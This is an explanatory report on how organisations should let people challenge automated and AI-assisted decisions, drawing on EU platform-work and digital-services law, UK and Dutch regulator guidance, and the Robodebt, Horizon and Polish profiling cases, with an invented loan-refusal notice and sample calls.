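The bank should also tell her what the reviewer will consider, so that she knows what to send. If she knows the reviewer will compare her credit file with any new documents, she can send a card statement. With the same information, another applicant may avoid writing a long complaint that credit scoring is unfair to a reviewer who can't change the scoring model.

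The last example is how the reviewer will present "their own decision and explanation". This wording implies that the reviewer reaches a decision and gives reasons for it. A telephone call may be the kindest way to give the result, but the applicant also needs it in writing if she wants to take the matter further.

The guidance calls for a direct route to the role or team responsible for the review, but the organisation does not have to name a particular person. It gives no reason, but the obvious ones are that employees go on holiday and change jobs, and that publishing an employee's name exposes them to angry customers. A direct route is harder to provide, since a general switchboard whose staff don't know about the review team doesn't count as one.

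The guidance adds that one person involved should be someone who implemented the decision, using the system's statistical results to reach a conclusion about the individual. This makes sense for an AI-assisted decision, since the loan officer who read the score can explain how he interpreted it. An automated decision has no such officer. When there is one, the bank would still do better to have him supply information and let a colleague decide the challenge, because otherwise he would be judging his own work.

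### The contact person in the Platform Work Directive

Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is more specific than most laws about whom a person can talk to. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. They can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that significantly affects them, if an automated system made or supported it. The platform must also designate a contact person with whom they can discuss and clarify the "facts, circumstances and reasons" behind the decision. This person must have the competence, training and authority to do the job.

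The article applies to AI-assisted decisions as well as automated ones. It also protects self-employed workers, except those who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms. That exception could affect self-employed drivers who offer their services to consumers through an app.

The contact person needs enough authority to discuss and clarify a decision, but not necessarily to change it. A platform could therefore comply by employing well-trained people who explain suspensions clearly but cannot lift them. Article 10 gives the staff who oversee the automated systems the power to override decisions and protects them from dismissal for using it, but Article 11 gives the contact person neither that power nor that protection.

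The worker gets a decision by using a separate right, also in Article 11, to request a review. A representative can make the request for the worker. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks, and the reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", so the platform cannot simply state that the decision stands. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

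The deadlines for replying to a review request and correcting a decision can conflict. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply. But Article 11 requires the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, which on a literal reading means by 15 March. If the platform replied on the last day allowed, it would already have missed the correction deadline. National legislators could remove the problem by requiring platforms to reply sooner.

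The platform must give written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, by the day the decision takes effect. Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Neither rule would prevent every mistake, but a courier who knew the reason on the first day could reply to it then.

Mistaken deactivations seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them, and nearly half of that group were later cleared. The figures are self-reported and the directive doesn't apply in Texas, so they are at best a rough guide to European platforms.

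Most Europeans can't yet use these rights because all but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for passing the necessary laws (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 3 December 2026). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch counted eight governments, including Germany's, that had not published a draft by late November (*EU*, 2026).

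A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so until a country passes a law to implement it, a courier there generally has to rely on the GDPR or existing national rules. The European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can begin infringement proceedings with a formal warning letter and eventually ask the Court of Justice to impose fines. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked.

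### The Digital Services Act and automated contact

Article 12 of the Digital Services Act is already in force and covers far more companies, but it requires less of them. It applies to every provider of intermediary services, from internet access providers to social networks. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the main rule, which requires a provider to designate a single point of contact through which users can communicate with it "directly and rapidly", by electronic means and in a user-friendly way. Users must be able to choose the means of communication, "which shall not solely rely on automated tools". A second paragraph, which appears in Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services*, requires the provider to publish the details users need to find the contact point, keep them up to date and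 make them easily accessible.

A provider can satisfy Article 12 without employing anyone who understands a particular decision. The article doesn't specify what training or authority the contact person must have, and it sets no deadline for a reply. It guarantees access to a person, but users whose posts or accounts a platform restricts then need the complaint procedure in Article 20 to have the decision reconsidered. Even access apparently cannot be assumed. In September 2024 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2024), formally asked a range of platforms how they were complying with Article 12, to decide whether they needed to do more.

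The two laws would work well together, because Article 12 ensures that a person can reach a human instead of only software, and Article 11 of the directive ensures that this human knows something about the case. Neither law applies to the bank in the loan example, but the bank could adopt both standards voluntarily.

### What people want from a review

Many guidelines on AI mention a right to appeal or contest a decision, but Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online magazine, points out that they rarely describe what kind of process organisations should provide. It is also often unclear what a person can contest. The woman might dispute the data, the result, or the bank's use of an algorithm, and someone has to tell her which of these the reviewer can consider.

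In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) studied which review procedures people prefer. They used a choice-based conjoint analysis, in which participants chose between hypothetical procedures that differed in who carried out the review, how they conducted it and how long it took. The researchers could then infer how much each feature mattered. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a timely result. In a survey, they also judged human review with participation to be the fairest procedure. They thought it gave them the best chance of a favourable outcome and of having someone fully understand their situation, and they also mentioned dignity.

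These choices were about imaginary decisions, and a real applicant whose car has broken down might prefer a software check today to a conversation next week. The study is still useful for designing a contact point, because a bank could easily provide a human reviewer but forget to let the applicant participate. An applicant who can only press a button marked "request review" cannot mention the card.

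The same research group later proposed, in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023), that people prefer human reviewers because they want control over the process to improve their chances, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

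This finding is awkward for the bank because the woman's card statement should be able to influence the reviewer, but an applicant shouldn't get a loan for being more charming on the phone. Staff who take requests can reduce the effect of charm by asking every caller the same few questions and recording the facts for the reviewer.

People judge the humans they deal with on more than friendliness. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) study how the choice of decision-maker affects perceptions of fairness, considering the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity. A sympathetic employee who can't open the credit file may seem benevolent, but the caller will soon notice that he can't help her.

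Online participants are probably more comfortable with forms than many of the people who most need a review. *Contestability on the Margins*, a project at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, therefore examined how marginalised communities in the north-eastern United States and rural South India deal with refusals in public services such as housing assistance, where no algorithm is involved. People faced serious barriers and often depended on intermediaries, such as lawyers and charity workers, to get further. These intermediaries cannot act for someone at a contact point that deals only with the account holder.

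### Choosing the channels

The decision notice should give the contact point, as the ICO's draft advises. People who learn of it later may already have thrown away the letter, accepted a worse loan or lost a month's income. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the regulator objected both to the automated suspensions and to Uber's failure to inform drivers adequately. The regulator's deputy chair said drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next".

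An organization should accept requests by telephone, online form and post, because no single channel suits everyone, and put all requests in one queue. The telephone is best for a person who doesn't know what to ask for, because an employee can help them work it out, but it excludes many deaf people and anyone who can't take a private call at work. An online form is quick and accepts documents at any hour. If a platform puts the form behind a login, however, a driver with a suspended account can't use it to challenge the suspension. Post is slow, but it helps people who have no reliable internet access and those who want proof of what they sent.

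Under the ICO's draft, how an organisation takes representations should depend partly on the "characteristics and needs" of the people affected, but the organisation decides the details. British service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers under the Equality Act 2010. The bank might accept requests by text relay or through a sign language interpreter, send letters in large print, and make its web form work with screen readers. For customers with little English, a translated sentence on the notice explaining how to get an interpreter costs almost nothing and may do more good than a fully translated privacy policy. The bank should let a relative or adviser act for the customer, with a simple way to authorise this.

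A case reference links these channels. The woman can telephone on Monday and upload her card statement on Thursday, and the reviewer will see both. If she rings again, she doesn't have to retell her story to someone new. The bank should send the reference with a short confirmation of when it received her request, what it understood her to be asking for and when she can expect an answer. She can then prove the date if the bank misses its deadline, and object if the employee recorded a request for a review as a request for reasons.

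Whether a chatbot may be the first step depends on what it does. One that takes the woman's name and reference, asks what she thinks is wrong and passes the answers to the review team does little harm. It may even help at midnight, when nobody is answering the telephone. A chatbot does harm when it decides whether she has a valid challenge, or keeps offering her articles about improving her credit score. Under Recital 43 of the Digital Services Act, chatbots are a possible means of contact, but providers should make clear when users are talking to one. Since Article 12 lets users choose a means that isn't wholly automated, a platform has a weak case for forcing everybody through a chatbot before revealing the human option.

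Three rules would be enough for the bank. The chatbot should offer contact with a human in its first message and whenever the customer asks for it. The bank should count the request as received when the customer sends it to the chatbot. The reviewer should get the whole conversation so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it.

### A model notice

The notice below is for the loan case. The names, figures and reference are invented.

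> **Your loan application: reference LR-20417**
>
> We have refused your application of 3 March for a £6,000 loan. Our software made this decision. No member of staff looked at your application.
>
> The main reason was a balance of £2,900 on a credit card. This figure comes from your credit file and dates from 31 December.
>
> If you think this is wrong, or that we have missed something, you can ask a person to look again. You don't need to give a legal reason. To ask for a review, you can:
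>
> - call the Lending Review Team on 01632 960417, 8am to 8pm on weekdays
> - choose "Ask for a review" in our app or on our website (you don't need to log in)
> - write to the Lending Review Team at the address above.
>
> Someone else can contact us for you. You can also ask us for an interpreter, large print or other help.
>
> We will confirm your request within two working days. A reviewer will consider your application, the data our software used and anything you send us, such as a recent card statement. The reviewer can change the decision.
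>
> Most reviews take a week. We will send you a written answer, with reasons, within one month of receiving your request. If we need longer, we will tell you why before the month ends. Asking for a review is free and does not affect your credit file.

The second paragraph is the most useful because it gives the date beside the balance. An applicant who pays off her debts to get a better score has become a better risk, so lenders needn't worry that naming a card balance as the main reason will help people manipulate the score. That worry is more reasonable in fraud detection, where explaining exactly what triggered the alert could help the next fraudster.

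The bank can use this text only if it is true. "The reviewer can change the decision" is false if the review team needs the credit department's permission. The main reason given for the refusal has to come from this application, not from a list of common reasons.

### A named person or a team

The main advantage of a named person over a team is that a particular employee is responsible if nothing happens. The customer can also return to someone who already knows the case. But the review stops if that person falls ill, and one employee can't cover a telephone line for twelve hours a day. The directive's wording allows either arrangement. It requires a "contact person" but doesn't require the platform to publish a name, and it later refers to contact persons in the plural.

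The sensible arrangement is to name a team in the notice and assign each request to one employee. The notice directs the woman to the Lending Review Team, and the confirmation gives her the first name of the employee handling her request, with the team's phone number in case he is away. Where staff have reason to fear harassment, for example when they handle suspensions for violent behaviour, the confirmation can give a staff number instead of a name.

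### Easy access and its cost

Each improvement to the contact point makes people more likely to use it, which raises the cost of reviews. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applications a month and a review takes 40 minutes. If 2% of the applicants ask for one, the reviews take about 133 hours, roughly the monthly work of one full-time employee. If a better notice raised the share to 10%, the bank would need four or five. Few people appeal most kinds of decision, so 2% is the more realistic starting point, but a finance director will also want to know the cost at 10%.

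An organisation can reduce the number of review requests by making the contact point hard to find, but this favours persistent people. A confident applicant with a weak case will get through, while one who works nights may give up despite having a strong case. Explaining decisions well is a fairer way to reduce requests, because it mainly discourages people who can see that the decision was right. A bank could save more time by letting staff correct an obvious data error and rescore the application at once, provided the customer can still have a full review if the application is rejected again.

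Some organisations have no serious problem with volume. Reuters reported that Uber argued its fine was disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. At that rate, one employee could telephone every driver before the account was closed by making about one call every two working days.

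## What customer-facing staff need to know

People rarely cite the law when they challenge a decision, so getting a review depends largely on whether the employee who answers the phone recognises the challenge. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people the bank refuses each month call to challenge the decision, and staff recognise 120 of those calls as challenges. The other 80 callers get sympathy or advice but no review, and the bank's review figures don't include them.

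Customer-facing staff need to recognise when a caller is challenging an automated decision, say truthfully what the record shows, write down what the caller knows and send it to the right team. They need to know much less than a reviewer, who has to weigh evidence against a score and resist automation bias.

### What staff told callers about Robodebt and Horizon

Two public inquiries have documented what can happen when front-line staff cannot deal with a disputed result. The Australian inquiry examined Robodebt, a data-matching scheme that relied on simple averaging, and the British one examined Horizon, which is accounting software. Neither system used machine learning, but in both cases people who knew that a computer's figure was wrong had to start by convincing somebody on the telephone.

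Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and claimed debts from people who had received welfare benefits. It took annual pay data from the tax office and often spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and lived on benefits in the second half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights for which they had truthfully reported no income.

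According to the royal commission's account, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand before Robodebt. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department could claim a debt from the tax data alone, and people who disagreed had to find their old payslips. According to the same account, quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the department then recovered the money by deducting it from current benefits, requiring former recipients to arrange repayments, and sending debt collectors after those who didn't respond.

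The New Daily (2023) published the opening of a telephone script that Centrelink, the benefits agency, had approved for one of these debt collectors. In it, the caller stated the amount and said, "we require payment in full today", without asking whether the person accepted the debt. A Centrelink worker told the royal commission that staff had no training in the human side of the scheme, although many of the people they dealt with were in distress.

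The British case began in 1999, when the Post Office started installing Horizon in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall in their accounts, and faults in Horizon sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) thinks it likely that prosecutors secured about 1,000 convictions based on Horizon evidence.

Sub-postmasters whose accounts didn't balance could ring the Network Business Support Centre. A former employee told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that this helpline replaced regional ones as branches moved to Horizon. Many callers complained that staff made them feel they were the only ones with balancing problems. According to Computer Weekly's *IT worker evidence reveals a toxic Post Office IT helpdesk*, the Post Office told each of the seven sub-postmasters in the magazine's 2009 investigation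 that nobody else was having problems.

Reporting problems repeatedly did not help. Jacqueline McDonald made 256 calls about transactions and balancing in the period before an audit that led to her suspension, and says she got no meaningful help. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report includes her account but makes no findings about individual cases, and the inquiry had not published the remaining volumes by mid-November 2026. Another sub-postmistress, Mrs Stubbs, had notified the helpline many times and kept her own paper records. In a passage included in the inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, a High Court judge found that the Post Office had simply asserted that she must pay, without a real investigation.

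The helpline staff may have believed what they told callers. Staves (2023), in *First Witness Statement*, recalls about six weeks of training when he joined in 2000, including two weeks of shadowing. Neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, told him of any bugs, and shortly before the sub-postmasters' group court case a senior manager circulated a message saying the system was robust. Linda Chambers (2023), who worked there until 2006, recalls perhaps a week of training in *Witness Statement* and didn't know of any bugs either. More hours of the same training would probably have made little difference, because staff learned to look only for callers' mistakes, not for faults in the system.

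### A curriculum for the front line

Training should start with a list of the organisation's automated decisions. At the bank, it might show that software alone decides online loans and credit limits, while a loan officer reads the score before deciding on a mortgage. Without the list, an employee can't tell a caller whether a human has looked at her application. If he is unsure, he should pass the challenge to the review team to find out. The list should also give each system's known weaknesses, information that the Post Office's advisers lacked. For example, credit card balances may be two months out of date.

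Staff need practice in recognising a challenge. "The computer got it wrong" is easy to recognise, but a caller may instead say "that's not my debt", "I've never missed a payment in my life" or "can I speak to a manager?" Some callers are rude, and some only ask why. Staves remembers one or two sub-postmasters who never seemed happy, and he thought this was often because they hadn't heard the answer they wanted. An employee who sees a caller that way may miss a challenge. When in doubt, staff can ask, "Would you like a person to look at this decision again?" This takes a few seconds and spares reviewers cases in which the caller only wanted to grumble.

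Explaining an outcome is harder, since an employee with no reason in front of him will be tempted to invent a plausible one. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) quotes a witness who told an Australian Senate committee that staff had said on the phone, "Your circumstances have changed", when they hadn't. An invented reason can also do practical harm. If the bank's employee guesses that the woman's income was too low, she'll send payslips instead of the card statement. He should read out the reason on the record, with the date of the data behind it. If no reason is recorded, he should say so and ask the review team for it.

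A bank employee should not promise a rejected applicant that the reviewer will change the decision, or that she'll be accepted if she waits three months. Nor should he tell her "They'll only say the same", which is also a guess and may put her off asking. He can safely promise what the bank controls, such as a written answer and the date by which she'll have it. Where the decision is a demand for money, callers will also ask whether they have to pay in the meantime. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that staff refrain from starting or continuing recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it. Staff need a rule of this kind before they start taking calls.

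When a caller gives new facts, staff should record them in detail. Bond Dickinson, a law firm that looked into complaints about the helpline's advice, could not pursue one complaint because the letter alleged only "conflicting advice", without dates or other details. Another complainant gave the date of her call and said what the helpline had told her to do, so the investigators could look for the adviser. Callers seldom know which details will matter later, so staff have to ask for them. They should find out what the caller thinks is wrong, how long it has been wrong, and what document would show it. They should write down the answers in the caller's words, read them back, and leave the reviewer to judge whether they are true.

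Staff must hand the case to a team that can deal with it. In Staves's first year, helpline advisers followed instructions in their database to refer balancing queries to Fujitsu's technical helpdesk. Fujitsu's staff often didn't understand how a post office counter worked, so they sent the calls back. A more recent instruction from Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, is clearer. Staff ask why the customer is calling and, if she wants to know whether an old debt came from Robodebt, transfer her to compliance staff on a number given in the instruction.

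Vulnerability can affect how a person challenges a decision and how quickly she needs an answer. Signs may include mentioning a bereavement, losing track of the conversation or saying that she can't open her post. The employee can ask what would make things easier, record the answer with her permission and tell the reviewer if delay would be harmful. He doesn't have to diagnose anything. The Robodebt commission recommended flagging circumstances on a person's record that affect her ability to deal with a compliance check, and said that the flag should never expire automatically. It also called for more social workers to support both staff and recipients.

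Finally, staff should report complaints that resemble one another. An employee who takes one call about an old card balance can't know that four colleagues took calls about the same problem that morning, so the bank needs a shared tally and somebody to read it. Staff shouldn't tell a caller that nobody else has this problem until they have checked.

Reporting a pattern only helps if managers are willing to hear about it. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, quotes a former Centrelink employee who said staff at their service centre thought from the first day that averaging people's earnings was unfair and illegal. Staff who wrote to the commission asked to remain anonymous because they feared repercussions. The commission recommended genuine consultation with front-line staff about new programmes, and a process for managers to respond to their feedback.

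### The loan call, badly and well

In the bad version of the call, the woman says, "Your website turned me down yesterday and I think the computer's got it wrong. I've paid that card off." The employee's screen shows "Declined". "It'll be affordability," he says. "That's your income against your outgoings." She replies that her income hasn't changed. "I know, it's frustrating, but everybody goes through the same checks and we can't override them." She asks if somebody could have a look anyway. "I can log a complaint, but they'll only tell you the same. Leave it three months, keep your balances down and you should be fine." He records the 170-second call as a resolved lending enquiry.

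He invented the reason, wrongly told her that nobody could change the decision, and made a promise about her next application. He also left the card, the one fact that mattered, out of his note. A supervisor listening for tone might still give him a good mark, because he was polite throughout.

In the good version, the customer opens with the same words. The employee asks, "You'd like a person to look at the decision because the card's paid off. Is that right?" She says yes. "Our software made this decision, and nobody here has looked at it yet. The main reason I can see is a credit card balance of £2,900 from 31 December."

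"But I cleared it on the ninth of January. I've got the statement."

He asks her to upload the statement or post a copy, and whether anything else in the application looks wrong. Nothing does, but she mentions that she starts a new job on the 20th and can't get there without a car. He adds this to the note. When she asks if she'll get the loan now, he says, "I don't know, and it isn't my decision. The reviewer can change it, but they'll look at the whole application as well as the card." Most reviews take a week, he tells her, and she'll have a written answer by 4 April unless the bank writes to say why it needs longer. Then he reads his note back to her:

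> The customer called at 10.40 on 4 March to ask for a person to review loan refusal LR-20417. She says the £2,900 card balance is out of date because she cleared it on 9 January, and she will send a statement. She disputes nothing else. She needs a car for a new job starting on 20 March, so please treat this as urgent. I told her the main recorded reason and the reply date, and made no promise about the outcome.

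This call takes just under six minutes. The reviewer can start work without ringing her to ask what she meant, and if the statement hasn't arrived by the end of the week, he knows what to follow up.

### How much of this the law requires

No law or guidance sets out this whole curriculum. The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute comes closest. In their December 2019 draft, they asked organisations to give staff general training on why and how to explain AI decisions, and to identify roles that need more depth. Their examples of these roles were technical, such as preparing training data. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* adds that compliance staff who speak directly to the affected person, for instance after a complaint, need a detailed understanding of how the organisation reached the decision and training in how to convey it. But a complaint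 reaches the compliance team only if somebody first recognises it, and the guidance doesn't list call-centre staff among its main roles.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act sets a broader duty, which legislators loosened in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate and use AI systems for them. They now have to take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any individual's level. They must still consider the people on whom they use the system.

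A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) says the final text creates a binding obligation of means instead of the purely voluntary version the Council wanted. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the obligation as "mandatory but measured". An employer that trains nobody is therefore in breach, but one that runs a sensible course probably complies even if some employees learn little.

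The article may not cover staff who answer the phone. Employees who act on a score the system shows them are using it, but those who only talk to people it has refused arguably aren't. The article also applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines by their capacity to infer how to generate outputs. Robodebt's averaging and Horizon would probably both have fallen outside that definition. An employer that trains its staff only on what the Act calls AI could therefore repeat either scandal with simpler software, such as a spreadsheet.

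British lenders also have to follow the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023. Its consumer support rules require firms to meet customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers, and not to put unreasonable barriers in the way of enquiries or complaints. The rules contain nothing specific to algorithms, but a call centre that tells customers who challenge an automated decision to reapply instead would have trouble showing that it complies. The FCA's separate guidance on vulnerability groups the causes under health, life events, resilience and capability, and these four headings would make a usable checklist for training.

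Under the FCA's rules, a complaint can be any expression of dissatisfaction, spoken or written and justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The woman's call could therefore be both a complaint and a request for human review. The bank normally has eight weeks to give its final response to a complaint but only a month to answer the request. If the employee logs the call only as a complaint, the bank may miss the one-month deadline.

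### Scripts and call-time targets

Call-centre workers may object that training is wasted if the employee has three minutes and a script, and the Post Office evidence supports them. In 2005 the helpline's first-line advisers had a target of around 180 seconds a call, and Staves, who was experienced, had a target of 168. The target applied to the average, so an adviser who spent fifteen minutes on one call was supposed to make up the time on others, which would take 24 calls at 150 seconds each. Managers also often cancelled the weekly training sessions when the lines were busy.

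Scripts also caused problems. A Post Office document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) describes a database of about 6,000 types of incident, which was meant to let advisers answer quickly, but Chambers sometimes had trouble finding the right entry. Staves thought much of the material was good, but that some solutions could be impractical because the people who wrote them had never worked at a counter. Advisers also had to fill in a resolution box before closing a call. Staves estimates that he resolved 80 to 90% of his calls at the first attempt, but a caller who gave up could look the same in the records as one he had helped.

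Employers can change these conditions. By 2022 the helpline's target had risen to 500 seconds, long enough for the good version of the loan call. A bank can exclude challenges from its average call time, or let staff transfer them to colleagues who have no time limit, without allowing that long for every call. If 200 challenges a month each take three minutes longer, they add ten hours, which is small compared with the 133 hours the reviews themselves would take.

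A short script can also help, especially for nervous new employees, if it consists of questions. "Would you like a person to look at this again?", "What do you think is wrong?" and "What would show that?" would be enough for most calls. A script is harmful if it supplies an answer before the caller has explained the problem.

Staves and Chambers describe their training, but neither had a comparison group, so their accounts can't establish whether it works or for how long. The Post Office scored its advisers. Each month, team leaders listened to five of Staves's calls and marked him on clarity, accuracy and tone, with a pass mark of 80 out of 100. These marks don't measure whether a challenge reached somebody who could act on it.

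The bank could use test calls to find out whether the training works. It would train a randomly chosen half of its staff in the first month and the rest later. Before the second group is trained, testers would call both groups with the same few stories, and the bank would measure what share of each group's challenges reached the review team with the key fact intact. To detect a rise from 50% to 70% at 5% significance and 80% power, it would need about 93 calls to each group, with no employee tested twice. Repeating the calls six months later would show how much the staff had forgotten.

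## The reviewer's authority, independence and time

The call-centre employee's note about the paid-off credit card has reached the Lending Review Team. The reviewer who opens it may be an expert in credit scoring and still be unable to help the woman. Perhaps he can't approve a loan, or he set the threshold that she failed to reach, or he has 30 more cases to close by five o'clock. Training wouldn't solve these problems, so the bank has to give him the power to change the outcome, keep him from reviewing his own earlier decisions and employ enough people to do the work.

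### What the ICO and the Dutch regulator expect

In the ICO's draft guidance, a human reviewer should:

- assess any reconsideration of the decision before it takes effect
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

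The ICO wants the reviewer to have both influence over the result and the authority to change it. A junior employee who writes a recommendation for the credit manager can influence the result but can't change it. However, the ICO's list doesn't include independence from the original decision or a minimum amount of time, so a bank could meet every item by giving a well-trained manager two minutes to reconsider his own refusal. The ICO also says that reviews must not be "tokenistic", which would probably rule this out, but the bank might not find out until somebody complained.

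The Dutch regulator's final guidance of July 2025 mainly covers human involvement before a decision and has four parts: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The consultation draft of March 2025 has the same four parts and explains each in detail. According to the press release for the final guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), time pressure or an unclear system can affect a decision's outcome.

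The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that assessors, its term for human reviewers, should consider every relevant factor, including those the algorithm leaves out, and should be competent to make the decision themselves. The regulator acknowledges that assessors can find it hard to defend their judgement against an algorithm's score. In one of its examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and doubts her leadership qualities, but an algorithm has rated her 9 based on her cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt himself because he can't express his impression as a score.

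Under technology and design, the regulator looks at how the system presents its output. A screen that offers only "yes" and "no" prevents an assessor from choosing an option in between, such as a smaller loan. A risk score shown in red can suggest guilt before the assessor has read anything.

The part on process covers assessors' workload, authority and support, and the stage at which they get involved. The regulator sets no minimum review time because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. Under governance, it wants organisations to write down their policy, train and consult assessors, and monitor the results. It also wants organisations to remain responsible for the outcome, so that they can't blame an assessor for a badly designed system.

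Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2025) summarises the final guidance with words such as "mandates" and "requires", which are too strong. The regulator, the AP, offers the guidance as practical help and says in the draft that not every question will apply to every process. But organisations can expect the AP to ask whether their human involvement is real. The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, told parliament that the AP had raised three concerns about the office's use of software to select taxpayers for checks. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax office could not yet prove that it did. The AP urged the tax office to produce a plan for testing its selection tools by 1 December 2025.

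### Authority on paper and in practice

An employee may have authority he can't use. In another of the Dutch regulator's examples, a manager receives an automatic warning that one of his staff is underperforming. He sees at once that the system has linked the warning to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to change the link. The bank's reviewer would be in the same position if he could decide to grant the loan but had to ask the IT department to remove the refusal.

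Fear of the consequences can stop a reviewer from changing a decision, just as a missing button can. This happened in Poland, where job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the method, which the labour ministry had tried to keep secret. The software used 24 answers about each person, 16 of which a clerk entered during an interview. It gave each answer 0 to 8 points, added up the points, applied weights and recommended a profile. People in profile III had no right to take part in the regular employment programmes.

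The clerk made the final choice, but had to justify it only if it differed from the recommendation. Clerks changed fewer than 4% of the profiles.

The clerks did not think that the software was nearly always right, although this figure alone could mean that it was. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The clerks had good reason to be sceptical. Instead of estimating anybody's chances of finding work, the ministry had adjusted the formula until it put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. A clerk who thought that a woman placed in another profile belonged in profile II was therefore disagreeing with a quota, though the screen showed it as an assessment of her.

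Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why clerks who were critical of the tool so seldom overrode its results. They attribute this partly to government policy and the way job centres were run. According to their study, as cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the staff handbook contained a warning that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped to design the tool told clerks not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

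Some clerks changed the data instead of openly overriding the software. If a clerk expected an answer to put someone in the wrong profile, he could enter a different answer to get the result he wanted. This may have helped the person being profiled, but it left a false record, and the ministry couldn't learn from disagreements that nobody reported. It also means that the clerks had more influence than the 4% suggests, which an organisation would miss if it tracked only its override rate.

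The clerks' choice mattered more because unemployed people had few ways to challenge it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained under administrative law. The government withdrew the system in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on procedural grounds, because a ministerial regulation rather than a statute had specified which personal data the system could use.

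A British Home Office tool has the same imbalance in its screen design. The tool, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends next steps to immigration enforcement caseworkers. The Guardian reported on it in November 2024, after the campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals through a freedom of information request. According to the manuals, an official who rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their own country had to tick boxes and write an explanation. An official who agreed could click "accept" and confirm that they had updated the case elsewhere, without giving a reason.

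The Home Office replied that the tool applies rules to organise work, and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits. That may be true. The newspaper did not report how often officials rejected recommendations, so the documents show that officials had an incentive to agree, but not whether it affected their decisions. The size of the incentive is easy to estimate. If explaining a rejection takes five minutes and an official has 60 recommendations to review in a day, rejecting ten adds 50 minutes of work. Colleagues who accept every recommendation can spend that time on other cases.

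Reviewers should write the same two sentences whether they agree or disagree with the software, saying what they checked and why it supports the outcome. There is a reasonable argument for requiring reasons only when they disagree, since software treats like cases alike and a reviewer who departs from it may be acting on prejudice or doing somebody a favour. But a reviewer can also agree out of prejudice. Requiring reasons either way takes more time overall, but it means agreeing is no longer the quick option. Similarly, the bank should require a second employee's approval both for every reversal and for every refusal that a reviewer upholds, or for neither.

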